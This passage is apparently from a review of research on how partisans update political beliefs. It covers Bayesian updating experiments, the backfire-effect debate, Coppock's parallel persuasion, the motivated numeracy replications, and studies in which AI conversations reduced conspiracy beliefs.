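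The most basic difference is that many of the political statements were about what *should* happen. Nobody can state the probability of seeing a piece of evidence "if taxes on the wealthy should be increased", so there is no likelihood ratio and no Bayesian answer to compare people's ratings with. A liberal who believed the claim about Russian weapons might have changed her mind about the size of the two arsenals but still wanted a smaller military budget to free up money for schools, in which case her rating would have stayed the same. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the non-political statements were mostly about facts and may have been easier to test against evidence.

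*Updating politicized beliefs* tested how 1,222 people responded to information of high, low or unclear reliability about neutral and political questions. People heavily invested in a political belief were reluctant to revise it when the information contradicted it, and ambiguous information pushed people further apart along ideological lines. Real political evidence is often ambiguous, so experiments that use clear evidence may understate how much people resist political evidence outside the laboratory.

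### Giving both subjects equally strong evidence

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by asking only about facts, measuring prior beliefs as probabilities and telling people exactly how reliable the evidence is. An experiment on skin cream and gun control, described later, does part of this by using the same numbers for both topics. Agranov and Detkova, in *Beliefs of Others*, came closer to a full solution with about 600 Americans and 12 statements that were either true or false. Ten were neutral, including one that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair and nails. The other two were political, one about spending on foreign aid and one about economic growth under Democratic and Republican presidents.

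Participants first gave the probability that a statement was true. They then received a message saying whether it was true, knowing that such messages were correct either 65% or 90% of the time, and gave a new probability. Agranov and Detkova summarised the answers with a looser version of Bayes' rule:

$$\log(\text{new odds}) = c \times \log(\text{prior odds}) + d \times \log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

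Here $c$ is the weight a person gives to her prior belief and $d$ is the weight she gives to new evidence. Both equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. The participants' weight on prior beliefs was about 0.55 for both kinds of statement. Their weight on evidence was 0.47 for neutral statements and about 0.38 for political ones.

Suppose Helen thinks a statement is as likely to be true as false, and then gets a message that it is true. Such messages are right 90% of the time, so by Bayes' rule she should now be 90% confident. With the weights that Agranov and Detkova estimated, she would reach about 74% if the statement were neutral and about 70% if it were political. She reacts too little in both cases, falling short by about 16 percentage points on the neutral statement and about 20 on the political one.

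This is probably the best estimate of the difference between the two domains after accounting for prior confidence and the strength of the evidence. People gave political evidence about a fifth less weight, whereas Kaplan's liberals changed their views only a quarter as much on politics as on other subjects. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Agranov and Detkova neither recruited committed partisans nor asked about policies or morals. Commitment may explain some of the gap. But the figures suggest that much of the fourfold difference in Kaplan's experiment came from something other than a general reluctance to learn political facts.

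The estimate is also quite uncertain. It rests on two political statements, which may have been unusual in ways unrelated to politics, and its standard error of 0.04 means that the true difference could be close to zero or almost twice as large. Agranov and Detkova call their comparison of the two kinds of statement preliminary. The estimate does not show a directional goal either, because it combines congenial and uncongenial messages. People who distrusted every message about politics equally would produce the same result. A later section covers Michael Thaler's comparison of political and neutral topics, which deals with direction.

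Agranov and Detkova also asked some participants to guess how other people had updated their beliefs. For neutral statements, participants expected others to respond to evidence roughly as they did themselves. They expected others to give much more weight to prior beliefs when the statements were political, but people in fact gave prior beliefs about the same weight for both kinds of statement. The estimate of this expected difference is imprecise, but it suggests that people overestimate how stubborn others are about politics. When Owen and Joe argue about handguns, each may think the other is less open to evidence than he really is.

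### When politics enters a neutral task

The comparisons so far all use different questions for political and everyday subjects. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) kept the question the same and varied the politics of the person offering help. Participants had to decide whether coloured shapes were "blaps", a made-up category with no rule behind it. Nobody could learn to recognise a blap, so the sensible strategy was to find out who seemed to be good at it.

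In the first stage, participants alternated between judging shapes and saying whether they agreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would interest young people in politics. After each answer, they saw the answer of one of four advisers, and for shapes they also learned who was right. The advisers were presented as earlier participants but were computer programs, each represented by a picture of an animal. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on only 20%. In each pair, one adviser judged 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, no better than chance.

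Participants then judged 120 new shapes, choosing each time between two of the advisers. They believed that a bonus depended on their performance. Marks and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with small changes the second time. Participants with no preference would have chosen each adviser 25% of the time.

| Adviser | Share of choices, first and second experiment | Rated skill at shapes out of 100, first and second experiment |
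|---|---|---|
| Agrees on politics, 80% right about shapes | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 |
| Agrees on politics, 50% right about shapes | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 |
| Disagrees on politics, 80% right about shapes | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 |
| Disagrees on politics, 50% right about shapes | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 |

People preferred accurate advisers, but they also preferred advisers who shared their politics. In the first experiment, they chose the like-minded guesser significantly more often than the accurate opponent. The second experiment showed the same tendency, but it was small enough to be due to chance. In both experiments, however, people rated the like-minded guesser as better at the shape task than the opponent who was right 80% of the time. Political agreement raised an adviser's skill rating about twice as much as accuracy did.

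They had reasonable evidence to the contrary. Each adviser judged 20 shapes in the first stage, and an accurate one got about 16 right. Someone who is right 80% of the time is about 47 times as likely to produce that record as someone who is guessing. But it is hard to keep track of four advisers while answering political questions, and probably few people counted. Ordinary distrust of advice does not explain the pattern, because it would apply equally to all four advisers.

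Marks and colleagues explain the result by the halo effect, the tendency for a good impression of one trait to improve impressions of others. Their analysis partly supports this. The mistaken ratings of skill statistically accounted for about 40% of the effect of shared politics on whom people chose to hear from, and essentially all of its effect on whether they changed their answers after an adviser disagreed. If this explanation is right, people wanted the right answer but misjudged who could supply it, rather than knowingly giving up accuracy out of loyalty to their side. Yunhao Zhang and David Rand's experiment on advice from political opponents, described later, tests whether such preferences are sincere.

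A halo can arise without a directional goal, and outside politics. Marks and colleagues cite earlier research in which people watched others judge financial assets. Participants gave others plenty of credit for correct judgments they agreed with but hardly any for correct ones they disagreed with. Advisers who shared a participant's taste in music might have had the same advantage in the shape task, but the study included no such advisers. Its results also describe only the people who passed a test of whether they knew which advisers were politically similar to them, 97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second.

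Political agreement also affects judgments of real expertise. In one study in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*, people judged experts whose views on abortion they knew. Agreement with the expert affected those judgments more than twice as much as a relevant academic background did. Abortion is itself a political subject, so this result is less striking than a preference for like-minded judges of blaps.

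People can also correct these impressions if they get enough feedback. In the three experiments in *Facts Over Partisanship*, participants saw repeated messages from sources on their own side and the other side, and learned from outside feedback which sources were reliable. They trusted their own side more at first, but this bias shrank or reversed as they learned. Marks and colleagues gave no feedback during the 120 choices, so someone who kept consulting a like-minded guesser never found out how often that guesser was wrong.

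## Do partisans stop updating altogether?

Participants in the experiments above gave political evidence less weight than other evidence, but they did give it some. In the 2000s, many people came to accept the stronger claim that committed partisans ignore evidence against their side, or even become more convinced of their views after seeing it. If so, Marta won't persuade Joe by telling him about her study of handgun laws, and she may make him more sure of his view.

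### Students who read both sides

Much of the case for this claim rests on Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006). It reports two experiments, with 126 and 136 American students, on gun control and affirmative action, which gives disadvantaged groups some preference in areas such as university admissions. Each student did a different task on each issue. In one task, they chose eight arguments to read from a board of 16, each labelled with the party or campaign group that had supplied it. In the other, everyone read and rated the same eight arguments, four on each side. Taber and Lodge asked the students to be even-handed and told them they would have to explain the issue to other students.

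Even so, most students rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. When students could choose what to read, the third who knew most about politics took 70–75% of their arguments from groups they agreed with. Students who were knowledgeable or had strong opinions spent 25–50% longer on opposing arguments than on those supporting their own side. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked students to write down their thoughts about some of the arguments, and nearly all the thoughts about opposing arguments were criticisms.

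The more surprising result came from comparing the students' opinions before and after each task. Taber and Lodge fitted a line to the two sets of answers:

$$\text{final opinion} = a + b \times \text{first opinion}$$

If $b$ is 1, the students have stayed the same distance apart, and if it is more than 1, they have moved further apart. Among the most knowledgeable third, $b$ was 1.27 for affirmative action after they had all read the same eight arguments, so two of these students who started 10 points apart would typically have finished almost 13 points apart. Students with weak opinions did not polarise in this way.

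This evidence is weaker than it looks. In the task with the board, a student who read six arguments against gun control and two for it may have moved towards the side he read more about, as good-faith updating might require. That can't explain the change in the other task, where everyone read the same arguments. But no group answered the questions twice without reading anything in between, so we don't know whether the arguments caused the change. Each of these slopes is also based on only about 40 students.

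Taber and Lodge themselves noted that earlier researchers had repeatedly failed to find polarisation when they measured opinions before and after. The famous experiment on capital punishment had only asked people whether they thought their own views had become stronger. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested for backlash in three large survey experiments, including a new version of the one on capital punishment. They found none, even in conditions that should have favoured it. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects some mistakes in the published article, and the corrected estimates still show people moving towards the evidence.

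### The backfire effect

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave the stronger claim its popular name, the "backfire effect", in a 2010 paper. In 2005, they had asked 130 students to read a news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. Some students read a version that also reported an official inquiry's conclusion that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had such weapons but hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

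According to a newspaper report that Nyhan quotes in *Corrections research in Washington Post*, 34% of conservatives who weren't given the correction believed this, compared with 64% of those who were. Nyhan and Reifler called such a result a backfire effect. They suggested that people may argue against unwelcome information so vigorously that they end up with more reasons for their view than they had before.

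Only about a quarter of the students, roughly 33 people, were right of centre. If half of them saw the correction, a difference of 30 percentage points amounts to about five students. The wording may have mattered too. Someone who firmly believed Iraq had the weapons and then learned that nobody had found any could reasonably conclude that Iraq had hidden them. In a second version a few months later, Nyhan and Reifler found signs that conservatives had become more willing to accept the correction, perhaps because the belief was by then more widely discredited.

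Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the effect on a much larger scale. In five experiments with over 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarised subjects on which backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired. The researchers told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that people across the political spectrum had moved at least part of the way towards the facts. But people were especially willing to accept a correction that contradicted the other side, so Wood and Porter did not think their results disproved motivated reasoning.

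Some apparent cases of backfire may be due to imprecise survey questions. If people's answers vary a lot from one week to the next, some will express more belief in a false claim after a correction by chance alone. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, found more apparent backfire for claims with less reliable measures of belief.

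Nyhan came to agree with the critics. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he argues that later research and press coverage exaggerated how general the original finding was, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. Backfire may still happen occasionally, but Marta has little reason to fear it when she talks to Joe.

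### Moving in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock thinks partisans respond to evidence but still disagree because both sides move in the same direction by similar small amounts. If 70% of one party and 30% of the other support a policy, and an article adds five percentage points to each, the gap is still 40 points. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) gives five points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, as the typical effect of a newspaper opinion piece, a video advertisement or a summary of research. About a third to a half of that effect remains after ten days.

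In one experiment, people read an article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, in favour of a flat income tax, and then rated their support for such a tax from 1 to 7. A control group gave ratings without reading anything. Among 860 online workers, the article raised Republicans' support by 1.13 points and Democrats' by 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, such as journalists and congressional staff, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29, though the Democrats' increase could have been due to chance. Ten days later, the Republican online workers had kept 80% of their increase and the Democrats 58%, while the professionals had kept less than half of theirs.

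Coppock considers these effects similar because both parties moved in the same direction. But the Republican online workers moved twice as far as the Democrats and had started out more supportive of the tax, so the article widened the gap between the parties by about 0.6 points. "Parallel" is therefore a loose description of this case, though the Democrats did not become more hostile to the tax. The article named its author as a Republican, which may have made Republicans more receptive.

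The same thing can happen with beliefs about facts, even when people follow Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose Marta is 80% sure that concealed-carry laws raise the murder rate, while Joe thinks the chance is only 20%. They both read a study whose result is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which doubles the odds each gives the claim. Marta's odds rise from 4:1 to 8:1, or 89% confidence. Joe's rise from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33% confidence. Both have updated correctly, and Joe's confidence has risen more than Marta's, but she still believes the claim and he still doubts it.

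Now suppose they go on to read more independent studies, all equally strong and all supporting the claim:

| Studies both have read | Marta's confidence | Joe's confidence | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 1 | 89% | 33% | 56 |
| 2 | 94% | 50% | 44 |
| 4 | 98% | 80% | 18 |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 10 |

Every study multiplies both of their odds by the same number, so Marta's remain 16 times as high as Joe's. Their percentages eventually converge, because hers can't go above 100%, but this takes several studies that all support the same conclusion, and research on gun laws is more mixed than that. An equally strong study that pointed the other way would cancel out one of the earlier ones for both of them. If each read only three studies that supported their own side, Marta would reach 97% and Joe would fall to 3%, even though both would have responded correctly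 to everything they read.

In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), five political scientists discussed what Coppock's experiments leave out. Coppock deliberately excludes party cues from his theory, though he accepts that they can push the two parties' supporters in opposite directions, for instance when people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill. But Eunji Kim pointed out that most political messages now carry such cues. John Sides added that American opinion has moved in parallel on a few subjects, such as gay rights and legal marijuana, but has polarised on many others. Andrew Little replied that this polarisation need not contradict the experiments, because partisans outside the laboratory often see different information.

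They also discussed whether we can learn much about motivated reasoning from the absence of backlash. Little thought that researchers had been wrong to expect motivated reasoning to cause backlash, since it would more often just weaken the effect of unwelcome evidence. Suppose Joe's log odds move only half as far as the study warrants, so his confidence rises to 26% instead of 33%. He has moved towards the evidence, as Coppock predicts, but his reasoning is still biased. An experiment that only measures which way people moved can't detect this bias. A later section takes up the harder question of whether the small changes Coppock observed were the right size.

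### Researchers who disagreed about rigidity

In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity‐of‐the‐right*, mentioned earlier, the psychologist Shauna Bowes and six colleagues examined whether some kinds of partisan update less than others. Members of the team had published evidence for three rival views: that conservatives are more rigid, that both sides are equally rigid, and that people at both extremes are more rigid than those in the middle. They first agreed on how to measure rigidity, which was difficult because earlier studies had used so many different measures.

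They listed 44 measures, and each of the rivals judged every measure separately, considering, for example, whether political ideology distorted it. Dogmatism questionnaires often do badly on this criterion because many of their questions are political. After discussion, the team unanimously accepted only one measure, how far people change their beliefs towards new evidence. They then used a survey of 2,012 Americans to choose statements that favoured one side or the other and sources that neither side particularly distrusted. In one pair, one statement claimed that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the other claimed that state economies do better under Republican governors.

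In the two main studies, participants rated how accurate a statement was from 0 to 100, read that university research supported it, and rated it again. The first study presented the evidence in a single sentence, and the second as a blog post. Depending on the topic, 54% to 68% of people raised their rating and 11% to 25% lowered it. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20 points towards the evidence and conservatives 18. In the second, liberals moved 15 points and conservatives 13.

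This small difference appeared when the researchers measured politics by how people described themselves, but not when they used people's views on specific issues. Extremism had a somewhat larger effect. In the combined data, an increase of one standard deviation in extremism reduced the change by 1.0 to 1.5 points, at most roughly a tenth of the average change. People differed a good deal in how much they updated, but their politics explained little of this variation.

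Some people lowered their ratings after reading supporting evidence, but nobody in these studies rated the statements twice without seeing evidence, so some of these drops may be ordinary variation in people's answers rather than backfire. Without that comparison, it is also hard to know how much of the average increase was genuine, as some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. The averages combine congenial and uncongenial statements, so they could hide a tendency to accept one kind more readily than the other. The studies are good evidence against the idea that one political group is closed to facts, but weaker evidence on whether everyone is slightly biased.

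The rival researchers agreed on the size of the effects but acknowledged that other scholars could interpret them as support for either of two opposing theories. They also said that researchers, including themselves, might need to update their beliefs.

### Conversations with an AI and a long course of facts

Most of these experiments used a single article or correction. People usually have particular reasons for what they believe, and a short general message may not address them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which over 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then exchanged several messages with an AI system that tried to answer their specific points. Their confidence in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

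Esther Boissin and others tested in 2025 whether it mattered that the evidence came from an AI. All 955 participants talked to an AI, which the researchers described to some as an AI and to others as a human expert. The conversations reduced false beliefs about equally in both groups, so the arguments probably mattered more than who seemed to be making them. But many conspiracy theories, such as those about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, are not closely tied to a party. People may also respond differently if told that the AI is politically biased.

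In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues chose a belief much more closely tied to a party. They recruited 871 conservative Republicans in the four days before the 2024 presidential election. Half studied about 24 short lessons on election security, including how officials keep track of ballots and whether non-citizens had voted. The lessons corrected false claims by both parties, such as a claim by some Democrats that Donald Trump's campaign had worked with Russia to change vote counts in 2016. The other half studied the three branches of government. An AI assistant could explain the material, but participants did not debate with it as Costello's participants had.

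Both groups earned bonuses for correct quiz answers but not for changing their beliefs, so it is less likely that people just gave the answers they thought would earn money. The table shows how much more confident in elections the first group was than the second, on a scale from 0 to 100. Sceptics are people who started below 50.

| Belief | Difference at once | Difference after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
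| American elections are secure, all participants | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| American elections are secure, sceptics | 14.7 | 4.5 |
| The 2020 election was fair, all participants | 10.9 | 3.4 |
| The 2020 election was fair, sceptics | 15.2 | 5.1 |

For all participants together, the immediate effects were 0.64 and 0.71 standard deviations, several times larger than Coppock's typical effect. Two weeks later, they had fallen to 0.29 and 0.24. These figures may be slightly too low, because Stagnaro and colleagues assumed that the lessons had no lasting effect on anyone who did not return. Trump had also won in the meantime, which could have made Republicans in both groups trust elections more. Even so, about a third of the effect remained, much as in Coppock's experiments, whereas the people who talked to Costello's AI had hardly gone back to their old beliefs. Stagnaro's and Costello's experiments differed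 in too many ways to tell why.

The lessons also made people about 8 points more confident that the coming election would be fair, although the material never discussed it. They had the largest effect on people who knew most about politics, whereas in Taber and Lodge's experiments the knowledgeable students had polarised most.

Earlier attempts to correct beliefs about election fraud had mostly failed. In one, fact-checks of Trump's claims about the 2020 election did not make Republicans more confident in elections. In another, people accepted corrections of particular claims about Arizona's 2022 election for governor but still believed that fraud was common. The long course may have succeeded because it answered many claims at once and gave people a reason to pay attention. But everyone who took the course had agreed to a lengthy study about politics, so they may be more open to information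 than most Republicans.

### Changing a fact without changing sides

A Republican who comes to believe that Joe Biden won the 2020 election fairly may still want lower taxes and vote for Trump. Nearly all the evidence above concerns beliefs about facts, though Coppock also studied opinions about policy. In one of his experiments, the effects of reading opinion pieces lasted 30 days, but the Yale Alumni Magazine wrote that it was impossible to say whether the pieces would change anyone's vote.

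Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter, their former critics, to test whether corrections change both beliefs and loyalties. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they showed people corrections of false claims by Trump, including one that crime was rising sharply. The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but did not make those supporters like him any less. Some may have been protecting their loyalty to him, but many will have supported him for reasons unrelated to crime statistics. Marta might likewise convince Joe that concealed handguns raise the murder rate and find that he still supports the right to carry them, because he values that right for its own sake.

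Preferences between candidates are not completely fixed either. Hause Lin and others reported in 2025 that conversations with an AI arguing for a candidate changed how people felt about the candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the United States, the change was only a few points on a 100-point scale. The conversations were about which candidate to support, so they don't show that correcting a single fact has the same effect. The researchers also measured what people said they preferred, and a small change in preference might not change a vote.

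Party loyalty can also undo corrections. Two weeks after a lesson on election security, a Republican may have forgotten most of it, while politicians and commentators on his side may still be telling him that the other party cheats. Nyhan therefore thinks that reducing such messages and preventing false claims from becoming part of a group's identity are more important than continuing to give the public more information.

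## Does skill at reasoning reduce political bias or increase it?

Helen was right that Joe's study of handgun laws covered only a few states. She may have noticed because she is good with statistics, or because she hoped to find a flaw. If both are true, her skill could hurt her reasoning as well as help it, since she might use it only on studies she dislikes. Kahan has argued that, on some subjects, skilled reasoners disagree even more than other people, which challenges the common assumption that better teaching of science and statistics would reduce political disagreement about facts. His best-known evidence comes from an experiment with a table of four numbers.

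### Skin cream and handguns

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults one puzzle each. Some of them read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes, which sometimes get better or worse on their own. One group of patients used the cream and another did not, and two weeks later the researchers counted how many in each group had improved. In one version, the results were as follows, though participants did not see the last column:

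| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Patients who used the cream were more likely to get worse than those who didn't. With the cream, 223 of 298 patients improved (75%), compared with 107 of 128 (84%) without it. Participants had to compare these rates to answer correctly. Two quicker comparisons make the cream look effective. Far more of the patients who used it got better than got worse (223 against 75), but this comparison ignores what happens to untreated rashes. More patients also got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107), but more than twice as many people used the cream as went without.

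Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on whether crime rose or fell in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns, compared with cities that hadn't. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer was that the cream or the ban helped in one version and did harm in the other. The correct answer to the gun puzzle therefore suited liberals in one version and conservatives in the other.

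Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. They answered 3.7 questions correctly on average. If people disagree about guns because they can't interpret evidence, the most numerate liberals and conservatives should have agreed most about what the table showed.

The puzzle was hard, and 59% of participants got it wrong. Numeracy helped a great deal with the skin cream: 75% of people in roughly the top tenth answered correctly, and politics made no real difference. Only 57% of equally numerate people solved the gun puzzle. To see why, it helps to compare how often people were right when the correct answer suited their side and when it didn't:

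$$\text{congeniality gap} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{congenial}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{uncongenial})$$

Kahan and colleagues estimated this gap at 25 percentage points for partisans who answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points for those who answered seven correctly. The next table shows how much more likely the second group was than the first to solve the gun puzzle, in percentage points with 95% margins of error.

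| | Correct answer congenial | Correct answer uncongenial |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

Numeracy clearly helped people only when the correct answer was the one their side would like. Researchers call this pattern motivated numeracy.

### Checking only the unwelcome answers

Psychologists often distinguish quick, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Many attributed political bias to System 1 and expected careful thought to correct it. According to the theory of motivated System 2 reasoning, people also use careful thought to defend the answer they want.

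Suppose Helen is good with numbers and believes that handgun bans reduce crime. If a table seems at first glance to show that a ban increased crime, she is unhappy and looks again. She works out the percentages and finds that the ban reduced crime. If a second table seems at first glance to show that a ban reduced crime, she is satisfied and moves on, without discovering that the percentages show the opposite. A less numerate person with the same views might also be unhappy with the first table, but he wouldn't know how to find the mistake. Helen therefore does better than him on the first table but no better on the second.

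On this theory, skilled people are more accurate than others when the truth suits their politics and no less accurate when it doesn't. They therefore answer more questions correctly overall, but they are also more biased, because the gap in their accuracy between the two cases is larger.

Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, had found a similar pattern with a different measure of skill. He gave 1,750 Americans the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents, and only 13% got this right. Kahan then told some participants that people who accept climate change do better on the test, and others that climate sceptics do. Participants thought the test a better measure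 of open-mindedness when told that their own side did better on it, and this tendency was strongest among those who had scored highest.

The numeracy result is less certain than its fame suggests. The congeniality gap was 20 points larger for the more numerate partisans, but the margin of error was 16 points, so the true difference could have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Only some of the participants saw the gun puzzle, and few of those were highly numerate. The "low numeracy" group had three correct answers, not far below average, so the study compares very numerate people with fairly ordinary ones.

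One unexpected result also suggests that loyalty was not the only influence. People with average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to solve the gun puzzle when the correct answer was that crime had risen. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban to fail, which may have affected their answers. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper, questions the proposed mechanism for the numeracy effect. A surprising answer can make people check their arithmetic even if they have no stake in it. A later section considers how far prior beliefs could explain results like these.

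### An argument about replication

The first published challenge to Kahan's result came from a very small study, Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), which reported that it had "failed to replicate" the result. The study found that people in general favoured congenial answers, but did not find that numerate people did so more. It also found that numerate people did better when they had to consider competing interpretations of the data. This fits part of Kahan's theory, in which numerate people can find the right answer but don't always look for it.

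Kahan objected that the study's 55 participants, few of them conservative, were too few and too similar in politics and numeracy to test his result. Sloman replied that each had solved more problems than Kahan's participants had. That measures each person's bias more precisely, but it doesn't increase the number of numerate people to compare with the others. The statistician Andrew Gelman published the correspondence in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018) and agreed with Kahan that the wording was wrong. Kahan and Peters also wrote a formal reply, in which they criticised the study's low statistical power and reported that their own replication had succeeded. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* page summarises the reply.

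Their criticism was fair, but it doesn't apply to some of the larger studies that followed. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, gave 1,202 people six tables each, on subjects including guns, welfare and climate change. People were more often right when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved their accuracy about equally whether or not it did.

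However, Baker and colleagues acknowledge a mistake in their materials. Comparing the two numbers in the top row of their tables always gave the correct answer. In the difficult version of their skin cream problem, for example, 25 patients who used the cream got better and 7 got worse, compared with 32 and 18 of those who didn't use it. The cream did seem to help, which is also the answer people would get by comparing only 25 with 7. On Kahan's theory, numerate people have an advantage when a shortcut gives an answer that is unwelcome and wrong. If the unwelcome answer is right, checking it will only confirm it. The study therefore shows that numerate people are not always more biased when they interpret tables, but it is a weak test of Kahan's explanation.

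Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, followed the original design more closely, with 3,000 participants. They committed to an analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable result afterwards. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, summarise the replication as finding no general tendency for numeracy to strengthen the effect of ideology.

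Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, showed 1,114 Americans tables on subjects that were highly political in the United States, such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines. Even the basic partisan bias did not appear, as Democrats and Republicans read the tables about equally well whichever way the results pointed. Partisans evidently don't misread every table about a subject on which their parties disagree.

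In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted one independent replication of motivated numeracy, in Australia, along with six failed replications and three studies with mixed results. This count gives a study of 55 people the same weight as one of 1,202, and a small study can miss a real effect. The original researchers could also argue that many of the samples did not represent the American public.

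### A larger American test

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to answer that objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. Each participant saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. The numbers were the same ones Kahan and colleagues had used, so the usual shortcuts again gave the wrong answer.

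People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their side (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). This gap is much smaller than the 25 and 45 points in the original study, although those were estimates for fairly committed partisans. The gap was still 8.1 points after the researchers accounted for what people already believed about the policy's effects.

More numerate people were more often right, but numeracy did not widen the gap in accuracy between congenial and uncongenial results. The benefit was almost identical for both, with slopes of 0.111 and 0.110. For example, if less numerate readers solved 40% of the congenial tables and 31% of the uncongenial ones, more numerate readers might solve 60% and 51%. The gap would be 9 points in both groups.

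On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the pattern seemed to reverse. The congeniality gap was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it. But Stagnaro and colleagues couldn't rule out chance as the reason for this difference, so it isn't good evidence that numeracy reduces bias about guns. Only the table about taxes showed anything like Kahan's pattern, and that could also have been due to chance.

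This is the strongest evidence against motivated numeracy, because it combines a large representative sample with the original numbers and several topics. It doesn't rule out that some people use arithmetic selectively. Some numerate people may well stop when they see an answer they like, while others are especially careful to check it. An average of the two groups would look much like the result Stagnaro and colleagues found.

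### Other kinds of skill

Reading a table correctly takes particular mathematical skills, and people could be good at arithmetic without being reflective about politics. Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (*Mind over bias*, 2026) therefore examined two forms of cognitive control in 504 people in the UK. One was cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning one's first answer, which Kahan had measured with the bat-and-ball problem. The other was inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, which researchers test by asking people to press a button for some signals but not others.

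Participants gave 4,963 ratings of news messages, and they favoured messages that suited their views on both political and non-political topics. Neither reflectiveness nor inhibitory control seemed to have much effect on this bias. On political topics, more reflective people were probably slightly less biased. *Cognitive Control and Motivated Reasoning* (2024), an earlier description of the study and its data, reported odds of 20 to 1 that the association ran in this direction. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

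Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, separated bias from ordinary confusion by showing each of their British participants two invented studies. In one, stricter regulations reduced carbon dioxide emissions, and in the other they increased them. Someone who thinks both studies show that regulation works has misread one of them, whatever their politics. But if supporters and opponents of regulation tend to make opposite mistakes, their attitudes are probably influencing them too. In samples of 556 and 1,198 people, more numerate participants were better at recognising that the two studies had opposite results. But participants' answers also followed their attitudes to regulation, and numeracy made no clear difference to the strength of that link.

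The best recent evidence for something like Kahan's view comes from a news quiz in Austria, Germany and the UK. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge news items about immigration, climate change, inequality, and a mixture of public health and controversial science. They measured ability with a short intelligence test and, less directly, with education. More able people gave more correct answers, including when the correct answer contradicted their views. With all topics combined, ability did not change the size of the congeniality gap.

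On the science topic, by contrast, more educated people were no better at judging the items, and they had a larger congeniality gap. After the first round, participants saw an informative but sometimes wrong report about the correct answer to each item and could revise their answers. On science, people with higher intelligence scores showed more bias in their revisions.

Cefala and colleagues found that more able people also tended to hold stronger opinions about science. This suggests a simpler explanation than Kahan's. Educated people may be more biased on this topic because they care more about it, without being any better at defending their beliefs. If Helen had strong views about vaccines and Joe had hardly any, Helen's views would affect her answers more than Joe's would affect his, even if they were equally intelligent.

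Difficulty may also matter. The congeniality gap in this quiz was much larger than in earlier studies with easier questions, and Cefala and colleagues suggest that people rely more on their wishes when the truth is harder to work out. But the studies also differed in country and subject. Baker and colleagues randomly assigned people to easy, intermediate or difficult tables and found that difficulty did not affect the bias. However, they varied only the difficulty of the arithmetic, and judging an unfamiliar news story may leave more room for wishful thinking.

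### Making the numbers easier to read

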